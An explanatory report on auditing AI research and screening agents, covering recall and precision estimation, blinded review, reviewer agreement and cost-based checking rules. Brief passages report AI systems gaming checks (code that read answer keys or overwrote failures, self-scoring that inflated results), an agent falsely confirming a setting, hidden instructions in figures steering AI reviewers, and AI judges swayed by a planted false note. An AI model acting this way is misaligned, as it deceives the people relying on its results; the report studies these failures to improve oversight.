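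Recall has risen quickly. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, found 99%. The lowest price of a verifier with 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with a single known error of a type listed in the catalogue. It doesn't measure false alarms, since a verifier that flagged every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether a verifier's findings were valid, but for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, so there is no precision figure to go with the record recall.

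Researchers can measure a verifier's recall exactly only if they know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), the team planted errors in a finished AI-written paper and left alone other sentences that an earlier check had judged to be fine. A flag on an untouched sentence counts as a false alarm, even if it correctly identifies an error that the earlier check missed.

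There are several reasons why a verifier might do worse on natural errors than on planted ones:

- Real papers often have several errors. Recall on CRED falls when a paper contains more than one, and the failing papers in *Into the Unknown* had faults in 2.7 categories on average.
- A planted error usually contradicts the rest of a paper that was consistent before. An agent's own mistake may run consistently through the code, the tables and the text, as the four missing runs did.
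- Someone has to think of an error in order to plant it, so the test leaves out kinds of error that nobody has thought of.
- Planted errors can be unnaturally common. Half of the claims in Queen and colleagues' test were false. Suppose an auditor catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones, which would give the same F1 of 0.965. If only one claim in 50 were false, about 36% of its flags would be right.

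Tests on errors that people have already found in real work avoid some of these problems. However, OpenAI points out that such a test of its code reviewer cannot show whether any new errors the reviewer reports are real, so somebody has to examine them. The reviewer's performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code when it had less time to think.

A single check may not be enough. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI agent ran a series of studies in which no human rated anything, and its reports were reviewed repeatedly until a review found nothing substantial. Every report needed at least three rounds, and the main study needed 21. The repairs introduced some of the errors, so the number of rounds doesn't show how many errors one review misses. But some corrections changed the results, including one to a count reported as 71 that was 67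 in the data.

### From 50 labelled runs to 800

Automated verifiers can also apply human judgement to more work than people could check themselves. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI systems 100 research tasks each, based on published science, producing 800 runs. Experts read complete runs, including the code, data and logs, and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Three of them independently labelled a sample of 50 runs and refined the categories over five rounds. Their final agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

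The team then built an AI judge to label all 800. It could open every file and run code, and it had to support each fault with evidence such as a log line, a file name or an exact number. Fei and colleagues compared it with a simpler judge that read only the transcript, once:

| Compared with the experts' labels | Judge with all the files | Judge with the transcript only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 45 patterns (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.53 |
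| Agreement on broader causes (kappa) | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Precision on the 45 patterns | 85% | 70% |
| Recall on the 45 patterns | 81% | 64% |

The better judge agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with one another, and people had to label only a sixteenth of the runs. It still missed about a fifth of the failures the experts identified. Unlike the simpler judge, it also had detailed grading rules, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

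The figures may also overstate the judge's performance. The experts had used the same 50 runs to refine the categories, and the judge's rules came from earlier rounds of labelling. A fresh set of runs would have been a fairer test. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in the labels for failures of judgement, such as sticking with an unpromising approach, because the experts found these harder to agree on than contradictions between a report and its code.

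### Referees that ran the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, reports the largest trial of AI reviewers so far. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents in 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing 936 studies and reviewing one another's work. People provided the topics, budgets and hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

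The agents also founded a journal, whose 1,408 reviews cost about four cents each. Some of its referees read only the text of a paper, and these referees could barely distinguish faulty drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections disclosed the limitation.

Reviews that involved running or inspecting code did much better. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found that none of it matched the submissions' claims. For example, one program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the right answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7%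 to 64.6%.

Text-only criticism was still useful as a source of leads. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones in 24 of 120. Rejecting a conclusion because of a major criticism alone would have been wrong about half the time, and ignoring the minor criticisms would have meant missing 24 serious problems.

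Maier concludes that the agents were reliable at checking numbers against output files and code against claims, but much less reliable at judging what the numbers mean. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and in one case plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance.

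The experiments were well suited to this kind of checking because most used small language models and the agents published their code and data, so a reviewer could rerun the work. A verifier can't rerun a chemical synthesis or a survey from code and data. Many of the agents ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots.

### Replacing people or directing them

The best argument for replacing human curators with automated verifiers is that most AI-written papers would otherwise go unchecked. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that worked for a few weeks and produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimate a full review would take them months. An automated verifier can check every number in every paper, while people could read only a small share of the papers. Each of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* took about 28 minutes to evaluate.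 Vaccaro and colleagues plan to scale up the agent that audits AutoAnalysis.

Human review isn't a very reliable standard either. According to Kirgis and colleagues, when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Recall on CRED also rose from 30% to 99% in eighteen months, so supporters can reasonably expect many of today's weaknesses to disappear soon.

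The best argument for keeping people in charge is that they still have to supply the standards verifiers apply. Scientists set the conditions in *Into the Unknown*, and experts built the failure categories for the AutoResearch tasks. Lean's kernel can check a proof's validity, but no program can determine whether an experiment answers a question worth asking. The judge in *Into the Unknown* gave one paper high marks for discussing earlier work. The scientist agreed that the discussion was there but objected that it never explained why the new method took the form it did.

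Making verifiers the final authority also gives authors a reason to manipulate them. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, notes cases showing that hidden instructions in published figures can steer AI reviewers. A person who checks the evidence behind a verdict may notice such manipulation.

People can use a verifier's findings without accepting its verdict. If the scientists in *Into the Unknown* had read only the papers that passed both the integrity and completeness gates, they would have read one paper instead of 135. Filtering this way could hide a good paper that was rejected by mistake. But most integrity failures involve something specific, such as a number that differs from a log, and a scientist can check that detail much faster than they can read the whole paper.

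Failure to confirm a claim is a weaker reason to reject it than evidence that contradicts it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tests a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers to their sources, and separately counts the sound numbers that the program failed to trace. Treating those numbers as false would wrongly fault the papers that report them.

Verifiers are not yet good at identifying which papers people can skip. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for this.

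Replacing people with automated verifiers already looks sensible for checking a paper against its own records when those records are complete, since the unaided reviewers in Queen and colleagues' experiment found almost nothing. Deciding what the results mean, and whether a paper counts as a success, still requires someone who knows the field. People and verifiers can also work together. One participant in that experiment challenged an audit agent's claim of a statistical error by pointing to a figure in the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim after finding that the two numbers measured different things.

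## How to design the audit

An audit should estimate a screening agent's precision and recall without relying on the agent's own account. It can follow seven steps:

1. Fix the success criterion before the run.
2. Keep the artifacts of every candidate, including the rejected ones.
3. Check the reported passes.
4. Check a random sample of the rejects.
5. Hide the agent's verdicts from the reviewers until they have reached their own.
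6. Adjudicate disagreements and measure the reviewers' mistakes.
7. Publish the count at every stage.

In a hypothetical example, an agent screens 10,000 candidates and passes 400. Reviewers check all 400 and confirm 120. They also check a random 500 of the 9,600 rejects and find two good candidates.

### Before the run

People who already know the results can shift the definition of success to fit them, often without noticing. A criterion set in advance makes this much harder. It should state which claim the reviewers are judging (that the work ran, met a threshold, answered the intended question or is new) and be specific enough for two reviewers to apply it the same way.

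First drafts rarely manage that, so a trial round helps. For *DMAIC-Bench*, a test of AI agents on industrial data analysis, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had experts review 30 of the agents' decisions and used the results to correct the scoring rules. The team then froze the rules and gave the experts 60 new decisions. Reusing the first 30 would have made the rules look better than they were, because the team had already adjusted them to fit those decisions.

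The agent should not apply the criterion to its own work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which agents that scored their own machine-learning models inflated the results, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data.

Reviewers also need labels for candidates they can't decide on. "Failed" should mean there is evidence against the candidate, "inconclusive" that a check took place without settling the question, and "not run" that no check took place. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows this rule when validating the training of language models. If one of its checks can't finish, the result is inconclusive or not evaluated, never a pass.

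Suppose the 280 unconfirmed passes in the example are 230 failures, 40 inconclusive results and 10 candidates that nobody could check because files were missing. Precision is then between 30% and 42.5%, depending on how many of the 50 undecided candidates are good. A team that left those 50 out of the total would report 34%. Readers can work out all three figures if the team publishes a count for each label, but not if it reports all 280 as failures.

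Keeping the artifacts makes the later steps possible. The team can't sample the rejects if the agent deleted its work on them, and can't apply a better check later if it kept only the verdicts. The logs matter too. Luthra and colleagues cite work in which Kalinin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the decisions behind some microscope experiments from the instrument's records but could not fully recover the reasons.

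### Checking the passes

If the reviewers' verdicts are correct, the agent's precision on these 400 passes is 120 out of 400, or 30%. This figure has no sampling error because the reviewers checked every pass.

A team that can make only 100 checks should choose the passes at random. If it confirms 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 21% to 40%. Checking only the best examples in an agent's write-up, or only the passes that look most suspicious, doesn't give a usable estimate of precision. Checking suspicious passes is a good way to find errors quickly, but the team should do it in addition to the random sample and count the results separately.

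### Sampling the rejects

Two good candidates in a random 500 is a rate of 0.4%. Applied to all 9,600 rejects, that rate gives about 38 missed successes, which leads to this estimate:

recall = 120 / (120 + 38) = 76%

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two finds. A sample of 500 could reasonably contain two good candidates if the true rate were anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%. The agent may therefore have missed between 5 and 138 successes, which puts its recall between roughly 46% and 96%.

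Checking four times as many rejects would cut the width of the interval by only a little under half. If the team checked 2,000 rejects and found eight good ones, the estimate would still be 76%, and the interval would be roughly 61% to 88%.

A team can learn more from the same number of checks if it knows which rejections were close. Suppose the agent narrowly rejected 1,600 candidates and confidently rejected the other 8,000. The team checks 300 of the close ones and finds six good candidates, so it estimates that there are 32 among the 1,600. It checks 200 of the others and finds none. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the confidently rejected group, because finding none in 200 checks is compatible with as many as 120 good candidates among the 8,000.

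Skipping this step altogether leaves recall unknown, as it is for Aletheia, whose rejected answers to Erdős problems nobody graded.

### What a clean sample shows

The figure of 120 comes from a simple rule. Let e be the share of all items that are wrong (or, among rejects, the share that are good). The chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

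(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is approximately −e, so

e ≈ 3 / n

With 200 clean checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.5%, or 120 in 8,000. With 30 clean checks, it is about 10% (9.5% without the approximation). The clean audit of data extraction in 30 AutoAnalysis papers therefore couldn't rule out errors in almost a tenth of the papers, even if the auditor was never wrong. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 300 clean checks.

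By the same rule, if a random sample of 100 rejects contains no good ones, up to 3% of all the rejects could still be good. With 9,600 rejects, that is 288, so the agent's recall could be as low as 29%. A small sample can therefore mislead a team into concluding that its agent missed nothing. If 0.4% of the rejects are good, for example, a random 100 will contain none about two thirds of the time.

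### Hiding the agent's verdict

Reviewers who see an automated verdict first tend to go along with it, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes the error of following incorrect advice from that of missing problems the system did not flag. In a screening audit, a reviewer who sees "passed" may confirm a failure, which makes the estimate of precision too high, and one who sees "rejected" may overlook a success, which makes the estimate of recall too high.

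The effect can be large even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI system was simulated, so the results may differ with a real one in a clinic.

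Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

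The review form can also affect the verdicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If reviewers can confirm a pass with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they will probably confirm too many passes. The form should require the same amount of evidence for both verdicts.

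*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI annotations of emissions tables, found that participants with a more negative view of AI made more corrections. Some of these corrections were unnecessary, but those participants were still more accurate overall. A team whose reviewers are all enthusiastic about its agent should therefore expect them to miss more errors.

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. In the example, the team would shuffle the 400 passes and 500 rejects into one queue, unlabeled. Reviewers would see the criterion, the artifact and the raw logs, but not the agent's closing message. After recording a verdict, they could read the agent's explanation and change their minds, and the team would keep both their first and final verdicts.

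Blinding won't always be complete. An agent may stop work early on candidates it intends to reject, so their files look unfinished. But partial blinding is still better than printing the agent's verdict on the form. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the form people used to check an AI judge displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards that verdict. The judge's measured error rate is therefore likely to be too low.

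Automated verifiers need blinding too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges that could inspect an agent's finished work by running code, opening files or querying a database. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had reached their destination but still marked the work as failed.

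In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Brown and colleagues also found that stating that a fault was present had far more effect than asking the judge to check for it. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it. A team that uses one AI model to check another should therefore leave out earlier verdicts and ask a neutral question.

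### Adjudicating disagreements

At least two people should judge some of the items independently, because a single set of verdicts gives no sign of how much they depend on the reviewer. As with AutoAnalysis's auditor, the raw agreement rate can be high by chance when most items are bad. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each confirm 120 of the 400 passes and agree on 352 of the 400, or 88%. If each had confirmed 30% at random, they would have agreed 58% of the time, so kappa is 0.71. Now suppose each marks ten of the 500 rejects as good, with only three in common. They agree on 97% of the rejects because both leave nearly all of them rejected, but kappa is only 0.29 because they disagree on 14 of the 17 that at least one of them marked as good.

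A low kappa often means that the criterion is unclear. Luthra and colleagues asked people to label whether messages between AI agents contained interpretation, and kappa between two of the annotators was as low as 0.22. The written rule covered any message with some interpretation, but the annotators tended to count only messages that were mostly interpretation. Rewriting the rule would help more than adding annotators.

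A third reviewer can settle the disputed items, preferably after reading both sets of reasons. The team should keep the original votes, since a total of 120 is much less reliable if it includes 40 split decisions than if it includes five. Reviewers can also make the same mistake, so measuring their accuracy requires items with known answers.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Planted controls are items that the team already knows the right answers to and mixes, unmarked, into the queue. They measure the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of good items they confirm) and specificity (the share of bad items they reject). If the team plants 40 good and 40 bad controls, and the reviewers confirm 38 of the good ones and reject 36 of the bad ones, their sensitivity is 95% and their specificity is 90%.

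Reviewers this accurate still distort the result. The share of passes that they confirm combines the good passes they recognise with the bad ones they let through:

confirmed share = precision × sensitivity + (1 − precision) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for precision gives a formula that dates from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), a paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

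precision = (confirmed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.20 / 0.85, which is about 24%. So about 94 of the 400 passes are good. The reviewers confirmed about 89 of these and about 31 of the 306 bad ones, for a total of 120.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share is too high when the true share is below a certain value and too low when it is above, so the correction can lower or raise it. With these reviewers, that value is 67%. Agents searching for rare successes will usually have a true share below 67%, so their confirmed precision will usually be too high.

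The corrected figure has its own margin of error, since 80 controls give only a rough measure of the reviewers' error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues developed their interval for AI judges checked against people, but it also works for human reviewers checked against known answers. In the example, the interval runs from about 10% to 32%. Adding 160 bad controls with the same results would narrow it to about 17–31%, whereas adding 160 good ones would hardly change it. Most of the passes are bad, so how often reviewers accept bad items matters much more than how often they reject good ones. The paper recommends starting with about ten controls of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

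The formula would not work on the reject sample. Reviewers who accept 10% of bad items would mark about 50 of the 498 bad rejects as good, so the figure of two makes sense only if someone rechecked every apparent success among the rejects much more thoroughly. That is feasible for about 52 items. Putting two finds straight into the formula would give a negative number of missed successes. Negative estimates also occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were below zero because the specificity estimate rested on just three items.

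With 94 good passes and 38 missed successes, recall is about 71%. Even if we ignore the uncertainty in the number of good passes, the interval for recall runs from roughly 41% to 95%, which is at least as wide as before.

The correction also assumes that reviewers make mistakes as often on real items as on the controls. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers raise similar criticisms, lists this assumption as a limitation. If the controls are easier than the real items, reviewers will look more accurate than they are. For the bad controls, false passes from earlier runs are probably best, because a verifier has already accepted them. For the good controls, the audit can use known successes that the reviewers haven't seen.

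No formula can make up for a checker that misses most of what it is looking for. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in an agent's conversations with customers. If such a judge reports almost no failures, there may still be many, so someone has to look at a sample directly. A correction can also leave the result too uncertain to be useful. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two experimental conditions could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points.

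### When another check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a reported pass is false, C the cost of acting on a false pass, and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × C. A check that always finds the truth is worth doing when

p × C > c

In the example, about 76% of the agent's passes are false before anyone reviews them. A $50 check pays for itself when acting on a false pass would cost more than about $65. After review, about 31 of the 120 confirmed passes (26%) are still false. A second, more thorough $200 check is worth it if a false pass would cost more than about $780. That would be true of a compound about to enter an expensive trial, but probably not of a paper that someone will read in full anyway.

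The rule also works for rejects, with the value of a missed success in place of C. Only 0.4% of the rejects are good, so a $50 check pays only if a success is worth more than $12,500. This is why most teams can't justify reading all their rejects. The random sample of 500 is for estimating the rate.

Real checks are imperfect. If reviewers catch 90% of false passes, the first threshold rises from $65 to about $73, and it rises further if they also discard valuable good items by mistake. The cost of a check also includes the value of other work the reviewer could have done in that time. For volunteers with a growing queue of security reports, that can be far more than an hour's wage.

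Some groups of passes can justify more checking than others. When the stronger desktop agent described earlier claimed success, it was right 88% of the time if it had finished within ten steps, but only 41% of the time if it had taken more than fifty. If a check costs $50, it would be worth doing when a false pass would cost more than about $420 for the short runs, or $85 for the long ones. A team could then automatically accept passes that are unlikely to be wrong and would cost little if they were, as long as it kept checking a few at random in case the error rate changed.

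### Publishing the stage counts

A single headline number hides most of what the audit found. The example needs only a short table:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Candidates screened | 10,000 |
| Passed by the agent | 400 |
| Passes confirmed | 120 |
| Passes failed | 230 |
| Passes inconclusive | 40 |
| Passes not checked | 10 |
| Rejected by the agent | 9,600 |
| Rejects checked at random | 500 |
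| Good candidates among those 500 | 2 |
| Controls judged correctly | 38 of 40 good, 36 of 40 bad |
| Precision | 30% confirmed, 24% corrected (10–32%) |
| Recall | 76% from confirmed passes (46–96%), 71% corrected |

Readers who disagree with the team's definitions can use these counts to recalculate the rates. They can also see which figures are weakly supported, since the whole recall estimate depends on the two good rejects. The team should publish the criterion, the way it chose the samples and the reviewers' individual votes alongside the table. (The corrected figures treat the 50 undecided passes as unconfirmed.)

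### A stratified audit of 60 decisions

Peng and colleagues used most of these steps in their review of 60 decisions. Their benchmark gives agents factory data to analyse, and some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, an agent should not calculate how well a process meets its specifications if the check shows that the process is unstable. A program marked a decision as wrong if the agent ran an analysis that the earlier check ruled out, even if its report disregarded the result. The team wanted to know how often the reports relied on invalid results, which a person has to judge.

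There were 566 decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course. The team divided them by the kind of check that had failed and by the program's verdict, then drew a random sample of 40 from these groups. (The other 20 of the 60 were decisions where the agent should have continued.) The groups were of different sizes, so each reviewed decision stood for a different number of others:

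| What the agent had to establish | Program's verdict | Decisions | Reviewed | Each stands for | Reports that relied on invalid evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable process | Wrong | 193 | 12 | 16.1 | 8 |
| Reliable measurements | Wrong | 148 | 9 | 16.4 | 3 |
| Reliable measurements | Right | 39 | 3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| A valid experiment | Wrong | 56 | 5 | 11.2 | 2 |
| A valid experiment | Right | 10 | 1 | 10.0 | 0 |
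| A real cause | Wrong | 65 | 5 | 13.0 | 4 |
| A confirmed improvement | Wrong | 9 | 1 | 9.0 | 0 |
| A confirmed improvement | Right | 45 | 4 | 11.3 | 1 |

One decision was not eligible for the sample, so the rows add up to 565. Multiplying the last column by the weights gives about 264 decisions, or 47% of the total. The unweighted figure is 18 out of 40, or 45%. The weights made little difference here, but they would have mattered a lot if the team had deliberately reviewed more of the rare groups.

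Three certified quality-improvement experts judged each decision independently, from sealed packets of files. Their agreement, measured by a kappa for three raters, was fairly high on whether a report had drawn a forbidden conclusion (0.72) and lower on whether it had recommended a forbidden action (0.56). They disagreed with the benchmark's answer on five of the 60 decisions. The team published the disagreements but left the answers unchanged, because changing the rules then would have defeated the purpose of freezing them.

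The 95% interval for the 47% figure is 31% to 61%. It is wide because there were only 40 decisions, from 12 industrial cases, and decisions within a case tend to be similar. Blinding relied partly on the reviewers following the procedure, since the files were on a shared system.

The audit still changed the scores considerably. The program scored only 17% of these decisions as handled correctly. The experts scored 50% as correct, because many reports withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. For the decisions where the agent should have continued, the experts were stricter, scoring 75% as correct compared with the program's 90%.

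Peng and colleagues also tested whether AI models could have replaced the experts by giving three models the same questions and packets. The models estimated that 30%, 52% and 72% of the 40 reports relied on invalid evidence, compared with the experts' estimate of 45%. The models were unanimous on 34 of the 60 decisions. Accepting those unanimous verdicts would cut the experts' reading by more than half, but only 88% of them matched the experts' verdicts. Peng and colleagues consider that good enough for sorting cases but not for estimating the overall rate.

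### Fixed rules and human judgement

Amazon uses Plumbline to check whether the software that trains language models works properly. Many faults are hard to notice because the model's prediction error keeps falling anyway. In one case, the software had loaded part of a model with its rows and columns swapped. The error started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training.

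In Plumbline, a coding agent decides which checks to run and in what order, but not how to judge the results. Each release has fixed rules for passing, and each check compares the training with a reference that doesn't come from the code under test. When the agent finds a problem, a second agent rebuilds the finding from the raw records, and a person then confirms it. The person also approves the agent's plan and any change that would affect what a check tests. Across three training frameworks and five models, this process found 61 problems, 32 of which had produced no visible failure.

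Plumbline also has a counterpart to planted controls. If a check's tolerance could hide a fault, the system inserts that fault into a copy of the data, and the check can pass only if it detects the fault. The team also examined a threshold that fails a run if its error is more than four times the normal random variation. The threshold narrowly separated good runs from bad ones. Errors were at most 3.44 times that variation in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times in failed runs with a known defect.

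When a reviewer accepts a new check, it goes into the next version of the set of checks, so the checks can improve without the rules changing in the middle of a run. The new version then re-evaluates the stored records, which is another reason to keep the artifacts.

Rules like these need a trusted reference, which exploratory science may not have. Luthra and colleagues had a team of AI agents run X-ray experiments on films of tiny crystals at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Established software controlled the instrument and did the physics calculations, and the agents wrote code around it. A single scientist guided the agents and looked at the results as they came in. Luthra and colleagues conclude that fixed checks can often verify operations, but that scientific interpretation often needs a person.

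Two errors show why it helps to have both fixed checks and an expert reviewer. The scientist had asked the agents to allow measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements were still falling on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. A fixed check on the actual distances would also have caught this, if somebody had thought to write one. The scientist also noticed that the software was reporting crystal orientations where the data had no valid peaks, which takes more knowledge of the physics to recognise.

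The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. Complete transcripts let the team trace who introduced, caught and fixed each error. AI models did most of this tracing, and people checked samples. The models that labelled each message's purpose did not see who had sent it. Errors that someone else introduced and the scientist caught made up between 8% and 18% of the corrected errors in the three experiments. These figures leave out any errors that both the scientist and the agents missed.
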